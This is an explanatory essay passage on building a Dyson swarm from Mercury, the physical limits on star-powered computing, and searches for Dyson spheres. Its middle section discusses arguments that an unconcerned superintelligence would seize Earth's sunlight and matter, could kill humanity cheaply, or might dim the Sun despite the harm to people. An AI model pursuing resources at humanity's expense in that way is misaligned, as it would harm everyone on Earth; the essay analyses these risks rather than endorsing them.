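Owners who wanted more energy than the Earth could safely handle would need another place to build and material to build with. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm, and calculated that machines could dismantle the planet in 31 years and 85 days. They were studying how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They estimated that the launches would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output, which the swarm would capture. Their plan for Mercury draws on unpublished work by Bradbury, who had proposed the Matrioshka brain.

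### How the plan works

Mercury is close to the Sun, has weak gravity and is about 70% metal. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance would have an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. If half the planet's mass became collectors, there would be 3.92 kilograms for each square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough, because most of the swarm would be mirrors of very thin film on a light frame, which would focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

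The work would start with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Their electricity would run mining machines and electromagnetic launchers, which would throw material into space. Factories there would make it into collectors, and the collectors would beam power back to Mercury so that the machines could launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions about this cycle:

| Assumption | Value |
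|---|---|
| Sunlight that becomes usable power at Mercury | 1/3 |
| Starting array | 1 km² |
| Share of the power that lifts material into space | 1/10 |
| Time to turn material into working collectors | 5 years |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | 1/2 |

Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. A square metre of collector delivers a third of that, or 3,000 watts, of which 300 are used to lift material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules (MJ). Since half the material is unsuitable, the launchers must lift 7.8 kilograms for each new square metre, which requires about 71 MJ. At 300 watts, this takes 2.7 days.

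The energy payback time is thus 2.7 days, and if energy were the only limit, the swarm could double every two days. With the five-year wait, it doubles every eight and a half months. This follows from the formula for growth with delays, g = a × e^(−gL), where a is 135 a year and the delay L is 5 years, which gives a growth rate g of about 0.98 a year. Binder estimates a similar doubling time for an automated economy on Earth, between four months and a year.

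The swarm would grow in waves at first. No collectors would be added to the original square kilometre for five years. The total area would reach about 670 square kilometres after ten years and about 226,000 after fifteen. Later the waves would merge into steady exponential growth, and most of Mercury's mass would be removed in the last four years.

### The energy check

Separating all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, so the difficulty is capturing enough of its energy. At humanity's current rate of energy use, the job would take nearly three billion years. The starting array would need about 190 trillion years by itself, while the finished swarm could do it in 40 hours with a tenth of its power going to the launchers.

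The table changes one assumption at a time to show which matters most. It uses a simplified version of the model in which lifting a kilogram always takes 9 MJ, although the energy needed would fall as the planet shrank. This version gives 36 years where Armstrong and Sandberg found 31, but comparisons between rows should still be a fair guide.

| Change | Years to launch material for a complete swarm |
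|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Starting array ten times smaller | 38 |
| Half as much power for lifting | 41 |
| A tenth as much power for lifting | 59 |
| Collectors ten times lighter | 24 |
| Ten years to make collectors | 63 |
| One year to make collectors | 10 |

The schedule is most sensitive to the time it takes to make collectors. Doubling that time adds 27 years, while halving the power for lifting adds only five. Making the starting array a hundred times smaller also adds only about five years, which fits Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works. But the time to make collectors does matter, and they chose five years as a cautious round number without deriving it from a factory design, so the estimate of three decades depends on a guess.

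Comparison with a less ambitious design shows how much the feedback contributes. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars, that would match humanity's 2019 energy use of 18.35 terawatts within fifty years of the start of construction. The complete Mercury swarm would deliver about seven trillion times as much power in less time. A gap that large requires nearly every new collector to help make more collectors, without interruption, for decades, and better mirrors couldn't account for it.

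### Factories and heat

The plan needs an enormous number of factories that can copy themselves from raw rock, and nobody has built one. The model includes the mass of the collectors but not of the mining machines, launchers and smelters, which would have to multiply just as fast. In the plan's last four years, these machines would lift an average of about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, some 26 times the roughly 10¹⁴ kilograms of material that people on Earth extract in a year.

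Armstrong and Sandberg rely on two general principles: that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task people can do can also be automated. They point out that an acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure and makes more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, while the machines on Mercury would have to make mirrors from iron ore in a vacuum. They also cite a detailed 1980 design for a self-copying space probe, which would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. A factory on Mercury would have far more sunlight and wouldn't need that fuel, so the probe is a weak comparison, but the five-year figure still has no engineering precedent.

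Heat may be a harder limit than machinery. Launching most of Mercury in four years would take an average of about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If the launchers lost a tenth of that as heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 kelvin to radiate it away, hot enough to boil iron. If the machines could stand no more than 1,000 kelvin, radiating the same heat would take over 1,300 years. Even if the launchers lost only 0.1% as heat, radiating it would take about 13 years.

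Engineers might avoid some of this by letting the cargo carry the heat away. A loss of 10% would warm each kilogram by about 800°C, making the launched rock and metal red-hot. Armstrong and Sandberg raise the related problem of cooling the planet's core as the machines reach it, and suggest that the core's heat might supply some of the power. Their schedule includes no limit on heat.

Much lighter collectors would avoid most of the problem, because the machines could leave nearly all of the planet intact. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same ideas, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the conservative assumption and better materials the daring one. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about 8 grams per square metre. Covering the whole sphere with it would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, though the frames, engines and power transmitters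 would add to that.

### Keeping the collectors in place

A rigid shell around the Sun would drift into it, as Wright explained. In *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, the Glasgow engineer McInnes (2025) found that if two massive bodies orbit each other, a rigid shell around the smaller one can stay in place under certain conditions. That could matter for some double stars, but not for the Sun, which is by far the largest mass in the solar system. McInnes also leaves out the strength of materials, and a shell would fail for that reason too.

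Another possibility is a "Dyson bubble", a cloud of reflectors that don't orbit at all. Each is so light that the pressure of sunlight holds it up against the Sun's gravity. The two forces balance when

σ = L / (2πGMc)

where σ is the reflector's mass per unit area, L and M are the Sun's luminosity and mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The answer is about 1.5 grams per square metre, some 2,600 times lighter than the material in the Mercury plan. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so the same figure works almost anywhere, except very close to the Sun or for enormous reflectors. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, shows that a cloud of such reflectors is generally unstable but could in principle stabilise itself if it were dense enough.

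Collectors in ordinary orbits have a different problem, which is that they can hit one another. Circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross if they are tilted differently, and a swarm needs many different tilts to catch light going in every direction. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated how long a swarm would last if its collectors lost their guidance and their orbits became random. For a thick swarm, the average time before a given collector is hit is roughly

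t = P / (2πF)

where P is the orbital period and F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers. At Mercury's distance P is 88 days, so in a complete swarm t is about two weeks. In a swarm that covered 1% of the Sun, it would be nearly four years.

Each collision would produce hundreds of fragments that could smash other collectors, so the destruction would accelerate. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, Lacki estimates a collision time of about two months, but finds that the chain reaction could grind everything to dust in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that such a swarm, left to itself with random orbits, would immediately destroy itself.

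Builders could lower the risk of collisions by putting each belt of collectors at a different distance from the Sun and tilting it only slightly more than its neighbour. The belts then wouldn't cross, and any that drifted together would collide at lower speeds, but most of the available space would be left empty. The planets would also disturb the belts. Jupiter's pull can turn a circular orbit tilted by more than about 39° into a long ellipse that cuts across other belts. Lacki expects Jupiter or Saturn to destabilise an untended swarm within a few million years.

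These results apply to abandoned swarms, whereas a working swarm could steer its collectors to avoid collisions. Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a major difficulty, because the collectors would have ample power for small course corrections. But in a swarm this large, even rare failures would add up. If each collector covered a square kilometre, there would be 4.2 × 10¹⁶ of them. If one in a million lost its guidance each year, about 1,300 would fail every second, and something would have to catch each one before it hit a neighbour. Lacki's work therefore doesn't rule out a Dyson swarm, but it implies that the swarm would need constant maintenance for as long as it existed.

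### Asking how hard the technology is

Forecasts of very advanced AI often skip such calculations. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Denain and Ho, discusses AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Such a prediction assumes that AI will improve very quickly and that enough capable AI workers could then develop the technology in a few years. Denain and Ho argue that researchers have studied the first assumption in some detail, but that hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build.

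They propose choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time and resources the project would need. They consider economic growth a poor substitute, since we could know that the economy had grown a hundredfold without knowing whether it could build a starship. They also put little weight on comparisons with fast-breeding animals such as fruit flies. They praise Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as striking engineering analysis, but it has no explicit assumptions about AI. The only public example they know of with such assumptions is Binder's solar design.

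One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho answer that we can start with something easier to describe, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If those systems could build a technology in a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. A failure by the expert-level systems wouldn't show that cleverer ones would also fail, but it would show which extra ability a prediction of their success depends on.

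Denain and Ho also point to past successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. They admit that they picked these cases to make their point.

Their method is useful for the Mercury plan because it separates what faster thinking could change from what it couldn't. AI systems that worked a hundred times faster than people could shorten the design of factories and perhaps much of the five-year delay. If the delay fell to 88 days, the time a collector at Mercury's distance takes to orbit the Sun, the simplified model would give about three and a half years. But thinking faster doesn't help a planet radiate heat. A superintelligence would need more efficient launchers, lighter collectors or some other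 way round that problem. Anyone who forecasts a swarm within a few years should say which of these they expect.

### Shade or heat

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block all direct sunlight to the Earth. Nearly all of the captured energy would end up as waste heat. If the swarm used the energy internally and radiated the heat evenly, the Earth would receive about as many watts as it does now, but as infrared from a surface at roughly 630 kelvin (about 360°C), which is too cool to give off useful visible light. The Earth would be permanently dark, and plants couldn't photosynthesise.

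The temperature is harder to predict. Air absorbs much more infrared than visible light, and ice and clouds reflect less infrared, so the climate would change even if the total power didn't. If the owner sent a third of the energy out of the solar system, for instance to launch probes, the Earth would receive two-thirds of its present power. Because radiated power varies with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth's absolute temperature would fall by about 10%, or 28 K, before any feedbacks.

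Doubling every eight and a half months, the swarm would grow from covering 1% of the Sun to covering all of it in under five years.

Building outside the Earth's orbit would leave the sunlight alone but cause the opposite problem. The inner side of the swarm would radiate infrared back towards the Earth from every direction. If the Earth would be at temperature T₀ from sunlight alone and the surrounding swarm is at T_s, then roughly

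T⁴ = T₀⁴ + T_s⁴

With T₀ at 255 K and a swarm just outside the Earth's orbit at 400 K, T is about 415 K, which is 160 K above T₀. More careful calculations give a similar answer. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere of solar panels outside the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K.

That figure comes from *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025). Peters looked for a sphere size that would suit both the panels and the Earth. Solar cells lose efficiency as they warm, and smaller spheres run hotter, but larger ones need more material. A sphere at the Earth's distance would reach about 400 kelvin, and its panels could convert at most 25% of the light.

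Peters's compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sphere, generate electricity equal to 4% of the Sun's output and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. It would also need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, more than Mercury could supply, since only about 30% of the planet is silicate rock and less than half of that rock is silicon. Peters told pv magazine that a project of this size is "absurd and comical" today, but that it illustrates unintended consequences like those of climate change. Still, with such a swarm, an owner who cared about the Earth could have nearly a trillion times the energy people use now without ruining the planet.

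### Whether anyone would spare the Earth's sunlight

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Its disc has an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius, and the light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun, so the Earth's share is R²/4d². Some people have concluded that even a superintelligence with no interest in humans would leave the Earth alone, because it could have almost everything else.

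In 2024 Yudkowsky argued against this in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and a share of it as small as Earth's share of the Sun's light was $77. He could easily afford to give you $77, but that is no reason to expect him to. Similarly, an agent that left Earth its sunlight would give up a little energy, and if it didn't value the Earth, it would get nothing in return. The argument assumes that the agent always has a use for slightly more energy, which Gallow and Thorstad give reasons to doubt. But if it does, the size of the solar system is no reason to expect it to spare Earth's sunlight.

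Yudkowsky also doubted that people could buy their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result called comparative advantage. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. After cars became common, horses could still pull carts, but the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their feed. To buy the Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to produce something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

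This answers people who think trade must always be better than taking, but taking has drawbacks too. One reader complained that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that destroying humanity would take fewer resources than trading with it. The objection is stronger because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's light. If seizing that light carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, the expected loss would be more than twice the gain. Another reader replied that a system with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone with almost no effort or risk. Leaving people alone might also be risky, since they could build a rival superintelligence. Bargaining therefore protects people only while they can still do some harm or offer something useful, and they might have lost both abilities long before a superintelligence built a Dyson swarm.

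A more promising reply is that the agent might care about people slightly. One reader cited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued for this possibility, and Shulman broadly agrees with him. Slight concern could be enough when the agent would have to give up so little. Others thought Arnault was the wrong comparison, because people would be asking to keep something they already had. One compared this to the founder of a small company asking for a $77 pension after a billionaire had taken over the company and made a fortune from it. Yudkowsky's defenders could accept all this, because his argument was only about agents with no concern for people.

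The amount of concern needed depends on what the agent wants to preserve. If it set aside a trillionth of the Sun's output for humanity, that would be 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 1/450 of the sunlight the Earth now receives and too little to keep the planet as it is. But it is 19 times the energy people use today, and could keep everyone alive in artificial habitats. The kind of concern matters too. One reader pointed out that an agent with a tiny preference for keeping people alive might also have a tiny preference for exercising power over them, and feared an outcome worse than extinction.

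Leaving the Earth its sunlight may also mean giving up more than 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The Earth receives light from the Sun's whole disc, which is much wider than the Earth, so at Mercury's distance those rays pass through a circle about 860,000 kilometres across. A single layer of collectors would have to leave that whole circle open, losing about 1.4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times the Earth's share. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune would be $2.3 million. More collectors further out could recover most of the light that missed the Earth, but building them would take more resources. The opening would also have to follow the Earth, so collectors would have to turn edge-on for a few hours each time they crossed it.

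To spare the Earth, the agent would have to give up the planet's material as well as some sunlight. Once Mercury was used up, the Earth would make up about half the mass of the remaining rocky planets. Giving up that half would matter to an agent that wanted more metal, unless it could get enough from asteroids, moons or the cores of the giant planets. The agent might therefore care enough about humans to let sunlight reach the Earth, but not nearly enough to leave the planet intact.

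## What a computer powered by a whole star could do

An agent that took Mercury apart to collect the Sun's light would presumably want the energy for computing. How much it could compute would depend mainly on how hot its computers ran, how far apart they were and how long it was willing to wait for results.

### The least energy a bit can cost

When a computer resets a bit of memory to 0 without keeping a record of what it held, it destroys information. Thermodynamics doesn't let that information simply vanish. It has to reappear somewhere else as disorder, usually in the form of heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can produce:

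E = kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

A useful calculation takes many erasures. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) estimates that one arithmetic operation on 32-bit numbers takes about 32², or roughly 1,000, bit operations. By that estimate, the Sun could support at most about 10⁴⁴ arithmetic operations a second.

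Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. An AI chip that does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 1,000 watts, roughly the figures for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. By the same squaring rule, the limit for a 16-bit operation is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the chip uses nearly 700,000 times the minimum. With such chips, the Sun's whole output would support about 8 × 10³⁸ operations a second, compared with 5 × 10⁴⁴ at the limit. Better chips could therefore, in principle, double the computing done with the same energy about 19 times, more than the 13 doublings that would raise humanity's energy use to the level of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

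Published estimates of the maximum computing speed differ mostly because they assume different temperatures. In his 2020 review, Wright gave 10⁴⁷ operations a second for a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 10⁴⁹ for one at about 4 kelvin, almost as cold as interstellar space. Scharf and Witkowski also arrive at about 10⁴⁷ bit operations a second. Their figure of 10⁴⁴ is lower only because it counts arithmetic operations on 32-bit numbers instead of operations on single bits.

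A smaller difference comes from how a sphere loses heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, added a factor of 4/3 that his review had left out. A joule of heat that passes by contact into a body at temperature T carries 1/T of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. A joule radiated from a surface at the same temperature carries 4/(3T), so a computer that cools itself by radiation can erase a third more bits.

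The figure of 10⁴⁹ is much harder to reach than it looks, because a complete sphere's temperature falls only with the square root of its radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would be at about 394 kelvin. To cool to 4 kelvin, it would have to be about 9,700 times as wide, with 94 million times the area.

### Shells within shells

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain was meant to get more computing from the same starlight. In his 1999 post, he estimated that a single shell of computers would use only about 30% of a star's power. If each layer ran on the waste heat of the next layer in, the whole nest might use 80% to 90%. The basic idea is sound, because a computer turns electricity into heat, and a colder machine further out can turn some of that heat back into electricity.

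Wright's 2023 paper shows that this brings no benefit to computers that already work at the Landauer limit. For a shell at temperature T around a star of luminosity L and temperature T\*, the number of erasures per second is

r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T\*)

Adding a second shell, at temperature T₁, inside the first would not increase the total amount of computing. The inner shell contributes (1/T₁ − 1/T\*) and the outer one (1/T − 1/T₁). The 1/T₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving (1/T − 1/T\*), which is what the outer shell could have done alone. With a star at 6,000 kelvin and shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin, the inner shell would do 26% of the computing and the outer shell 74%.

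The result changes if the engines or the computers are less than ideal. The table applies Wright's formulas to the same two shells. In each pair of rows, 100 is what a single shell with ideal engines would achieve. The "weaker engines" follow a standard formula for heat engines running at full power.

| | One shell (300 K) | Two shells (1,000 K and 300 K) |
|---|---|---|
| At the Landauer limit, ideal engines | 100 | 100 |
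| At the Landauer limit, weaker engines | 82 | 66 |
| Fixed energy per operation, ideal engines | 100 | 161 |
| Fixed energy per operation, weaker engines | 82 | 110 |

At the Landauer limit, an operation takes less energy in a colder computer, so it makes sense to save the energy for the coldest shell. If an operation takes the same energy at any temperature, as is roughly true of computers that use far more than the limit requires, then using the energy twice is better than using it once. Today's chips are in this second situation, and Wright accepts that it could justify a Matrioshka brain.

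Today's chips also have to stay cool, which limits how much computing an outer shell could do with their heat. Suppose the inner shell ran at 350 kelvin, near the temperature at which modern chips slow down. An outer shell at 100 kelvin could add about 76% to the total computing, but it would need 150 times the inner shell's area. Improving the chips would almost certainly be a better use of effort.

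### Small and hot

A builder with too little material to surround the star would get the most computing by placing it as close to the star as it can survive, because the stronger sunlight there more than makes up for the lower efficiency of a hot machine. Once the collectors catch most of the light, more material can only make the sphere larger and colder. The computing rate then grows as the fourth root of the area, so doubling the material adds only about 19%, and doubling the computing rate takes sixteen times the material. By Wright's formula, a complete sphere at Mercury's distance would do about 60% as much computing as one at the Earth's distance, with only 15% of the area.

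Real swarms would do somewhat worse than complete shells, because collectors in random orbits shade one another. Wright finds that the best swarm for computing would have collectors with a total area roughly twice that of the sphere they orbit on, and would still let about 14% of the light escape.

Wright calculates upper limits and doesn't propose a design. He assumes that a sphere gives off energy as fast as it receives it and that the star radiates like an ideal hot body. He also assumes that optical circulators, which steer light according to its direction of travel, stop the shells from sending heat back towards the star. Most practical complications would lower his figures without changing his conclusion that small, hot spheres are preferable. That conclusion would change if material were almost free, because a builder could then keep enlarging the sphere even for small gains.

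### How far apart the parts would be

Light takes about 500 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a signal would take about 1,000 seconds to cross a sphere of that size. A processor running at two billion cycles a second would go through two trillion cycles while waiting for the signal. A signal would take 112 days to cross the sphere at 4 kelvin. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, includes communication among the physical limits on any intelligent being, whatever its motives or technology.

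A star-sized computer would therefore work as a collection of loosely connected computers, though each could be enormous. The table divides a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun into square patches. The assumed task has a million steps, each of which has to wait for one signal to cross the patch.

| Width of patch | Power, as a multiple of all human energy use | Waiting time over a million steps |
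|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 6 | 17 minutes |
| 300,000 km | 6 million | 12 days |
| Whole sphere | 19 trillion | 32 years |

The delay hardly matters for work that splits into independent pieces, such as testing billions of possible drugs or running many separate simulations, but it matters a great deal when every step depends on results from everywhere else. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, make the same distinction for a civilisation so large that a message takes 326 million years to cross it. If it valued the happiness of individual minds, each region could pursue that goal on its own, but if it needed a fully updated picture of the whole before each decision, it would have to think extremely slowly.

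Self-improvement falls between these cases. Different patches could test different chip designs or train different AI models, and a delay of 17 minutes is trivial when an experiment takes a month. But the processors in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a single run would probably have to stay within one patch. Beyond that size, more energy would allow more experiments but not larger ones. This limit is high, since even a patch 300 kilometres wide would have more power than humanity uses now. Still, if progress depended on ever larger experiments, a star's worth of computers would speed it up less than in proportion to their number.

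A very fast mind might also have trouble remaining a single agent. If it thought a million times faster than a person, the 1,000 seconds a message might take to travel between copies on opposite sides of the Sun would feel like 32 years, and the copies could form different plans in the meantime.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures. Consider an AND gate, which takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information about its input to run backwards. As Sandberg and colleagues explain, a computer can do any calculation reversibly by storing each intermediate result, writing out the answer and then running the steps backwards to clear its memory. In principle it has to spend energy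 only on setting up the input and writing the output.

Reversible computing needs more memory and more steps, and it may be slow. It also can't avoid erasure entirely, because heat and quantum effects occasionally flip bits, and correcting these errors requires erasing information. The Sun's output would then limit how many errors a computer could correct each second, and only indirectly how many operations it could perform. If a machine made one error in every million operations, 10⁴⁷ erasures a second would support 10⁵³ operations a second.

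Reversible computing weakens the link between wanting compute and wanting energy. An agent with good reversible computers might run short of hardware long before it ran short of power. It would still have a reason to take planets apart, but more to build computers than to build solar collectors.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so the same energy could erase more bits in a colder universe. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will level off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. By their figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy then would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe would today.

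They call the strategy aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and offer it as a possible reason why we see no aliens. The civilisation would first expand to secure raw materials and then wait to use them, so the proposal is not an argument against gathering resources.

Waiting makes sense only for an agent that is extremely unlikely to lose its store to a rival or an accident. On these figures, the gain from waiting doubles every 10 to 14 billion years, so an agent with a greater than one-in-14-billion chance of losing its store each year would do better to use it now. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to face few dangers. They also point out that these civilisations could switch themselves off so that the wait seemed short, though this wouldn't make a rival less likely to appear.

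Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a more basic problem. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer has to send its disorder into the background radiation, but it could instead put the disorder into any system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. For example, if an engine sits between a hot tank and a cold tank, heat flowing through the engine can power erasures, and the disorder from the computer's memory ends up in the cold tank. The number of erasures available depends on how far the tanks are from reaching the same temperature, and is the same today as it would be in a trillion years.

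The universe is now full of such differences, for example between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that an agent capable of reversible computing has no reason to wait until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all these differences.

After that, patience would pay. Their formula for the erasures available from a warm store at temperature T_R, when the background is at T, is proportional to

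T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

For a store at 300 kelvin, this gives about 94 with the background at 3 kelvin and about 992 at 0.3 kelvin, so waiting would yield roughly ten times as many. Even then, the agent could enclose some of the background radiation in a large box and, as space outside cooled, run a heat engine on the temperature difference. The cooling of the universe therefore gives the agent another reason to take control of matter, even if it is cold and inert. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, including how radiation thins as space expands. But if their correction is right, it removes the main reason to delay and strengthens the reason to acquire matter.

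### Using fuel slowly

An agent with a fixed store of fuel can also get more computing from it by burning it slowly. A computer's own heat raises its temperature, T, in proportion to the fourth root of its power, P. The rate at which it can erase bits is proportional to P/T, or P^(3/4), while the fuel lasts for a time proportional to 1/P. Total erasures are therefore proportional to P^(−1/4), so an agent that burned its fuel sixteen times more slowly would get twice as much computing from it.

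There is a limit to how slowly the computer should run. Bennett and colleagues note that friction in each operation falls as it slows down, but errors build up with time. Suppose an operation that takes one nanosecond produces 1 unit of disorder from friction and 0.01 from errors. At ten nanoseconds, each source produces 0.1, for a total of 0.2. At a hundred nanoseconds, friction produces 0.01 and errors produce 1, bringing the total back to 1.01.

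Starlight is harder to save than fuel because the Sun shines whether or not anyone uses its light. Wright points out that a sphere couldn't store the Sun's output for long as heat or motion without breaking apart. An agent that wanted to save the energy might therefore try to make the star burn more slowly. In a post on the forum LessWrong, SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues that almost any superintelligence that planned far enough ahead would do this by removing some of the Sun's gas. Halving a star's mass would cut its brightness to about an eleventh and make it last about 5.7 times as long. Wright mentions that a sphere could also reflect energy back into the star, which should make it expand and dim.

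The forum post is weak support for such a strong conclusion. Its formula applies to stars of 2 to 20 times the Sun's mass, and LessWrong marked the post as below its standard for new users. The arithmetic also shows that the lighter star would produce only about half as much energy over its life (5.7/11 ≈ 0.5). Any saving would have to come from the gas that the agent removed and kept for later. On the same figures, the Earth's absolute temperature would fall by nearly half, so people here would suffer badly.

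Sandberg and colleagues give a reason not to capture a star's light. A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life. An agent that could convert matter into energy some other way, perhaps with black holes, would lose almost nothing by letting stars burn and would gain comparatively little by capturing their light. For such an agent, a Dyson swarm would be at most a temporary source of power. However, nobody knows how to build such a converter, and an agent limited to fusion would have more reason to care about the hydrogen that stars use up.

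### When efficiency would serve better

An agent with chips like today's should improve them well before building a Dyson swarm. If the world's data centres put all 55 gigawatts of their electricity into computing at the Landauer limit, they would do as much computing as today's AI chips would with about 1,900 times humanity's total energy use. Efficiency gains increase computing power without dismantling planets or adding heat to the Earth.

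Ordinary circuits will probably not reach the Landauer limit. They hold each bit in place with an energy barrier, and the chance that heat flips the bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. A barrier of 40kT makes this chance about 4 in 10¹⁸, but a circuit that loses the barrier's energy as heat at each operation uses 58 times the Landauer limit. That would leave 13 or 14 doublings of efficiency, about a 12,000-fold gain, instead of 19. An agent that needed a thousand times today's computing could still get it without using more energy.

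Once further improvements to the chips are hard to find, gathering more energy becomes the better way to increase computing, provided that the work divides into independent parts and the agent wants the results soon. Expanding the swarm then adds computing in proportion to its size, but only until it has captured most of the star's light. An agent with an open-ended goal would pursue both efficiency and energy, because the gains multiply. Ten times the efficiency on ten times the energy gives a hundred times the computing. If the agent were also patient and had good reversible computers, it might want the solar system's matter more urgently than the Sun's light.

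## What searches for Dyson spheres have found, and what the absence shows

If a superintelligence would want a star's energy, older civilisations elsewhere may already have built Dyson spheres to collect it. Astronomers have searched for these structures since the 1980s and haven't confirmed one. How strongly this counts against the idea that a superintelligence would seek that much energy depends on what astronomers could have detected and how many civilisations there were to find.

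### The waste-heat test

A swarm that captures starlight has to get rid of the same amount of energy, and nearly all of it leaves as heat. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues that storing the energy or sending it away in a narrow beam could avoid this heat, but that neither could handle a star's output indefinitely. Chemical storage holds about one electronvolt per atom, so a battery made from all the atoms in Jupiter would be full after about 15 years of the Sun's total output. A beam could carry energy away unseen, but the swarm couldn't also use that energy for computing.

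The heat makes a star look too bright in the infrared. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report, gives a formula for the change in brightness at long infrared wavelengths:

change = γ × (T\* / T)³ − α

Here α is the share of the starlight that the swarm captures, γ is the share the swarm gives off as heat, T\* is the star's temperature and T is the swarm's. Suppose a swarm at 300 kelvin captures 1% of the light of a star at 5,800 kelvin. In visible light the star dims by 1%, which would be hard to notice. At long infrared wavelengths, the star and swarm together are about 73 times as bright as the star alone.

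Warm dust has the same effect, and young stars and many galaxies have plenty of it. The Earth's atmosphere also makes these wavelengths hard to study from the ground. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, Wright counts only three space missions that have mapped the whole sky in the mid-infrared: IRAS, AKARI and WISE.

### Searches of whole galaxies

The largest search for galaxies full of Dyson spheres used WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies. According to *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016), the survey found none and ruled out the possibility that any galaxy in the sample turned 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Its limits were weaker for galaxies that captured a half or a quarter of their starlight.

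Lacki also explains why such galaxies might be rare even if advanced civilisations were common. Most of a galaxy's light comes from stars much brighter than the Sun. A Dyson sphere of living quarters, with a tonne of material per square metre, would need about 60 Earth masses around the Sun and about 150 Jupiter masses around a star 800 times as bright. Thin solar collectors would avoid this problem and could work at temperatures much too low for people to live in.

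Lacki therefore looked for a colder structure, a galaxy whose inhabitants had filled it with artificial dust until no starlight escaped. Such a galaxy would glow in microwaves, at a temperature barely above that of the background radiation. The Planck satellite had already mapped the sky at those wavelengths, and none of the sources in its 100-gigahertz catalogue had the right spectrum. That rules out shrouded versions of galaxies like ours within about 2.3 billion light-years, a region with some three million galaxies and, by his estimate, 3 × 10¹⁷ rocky planets.

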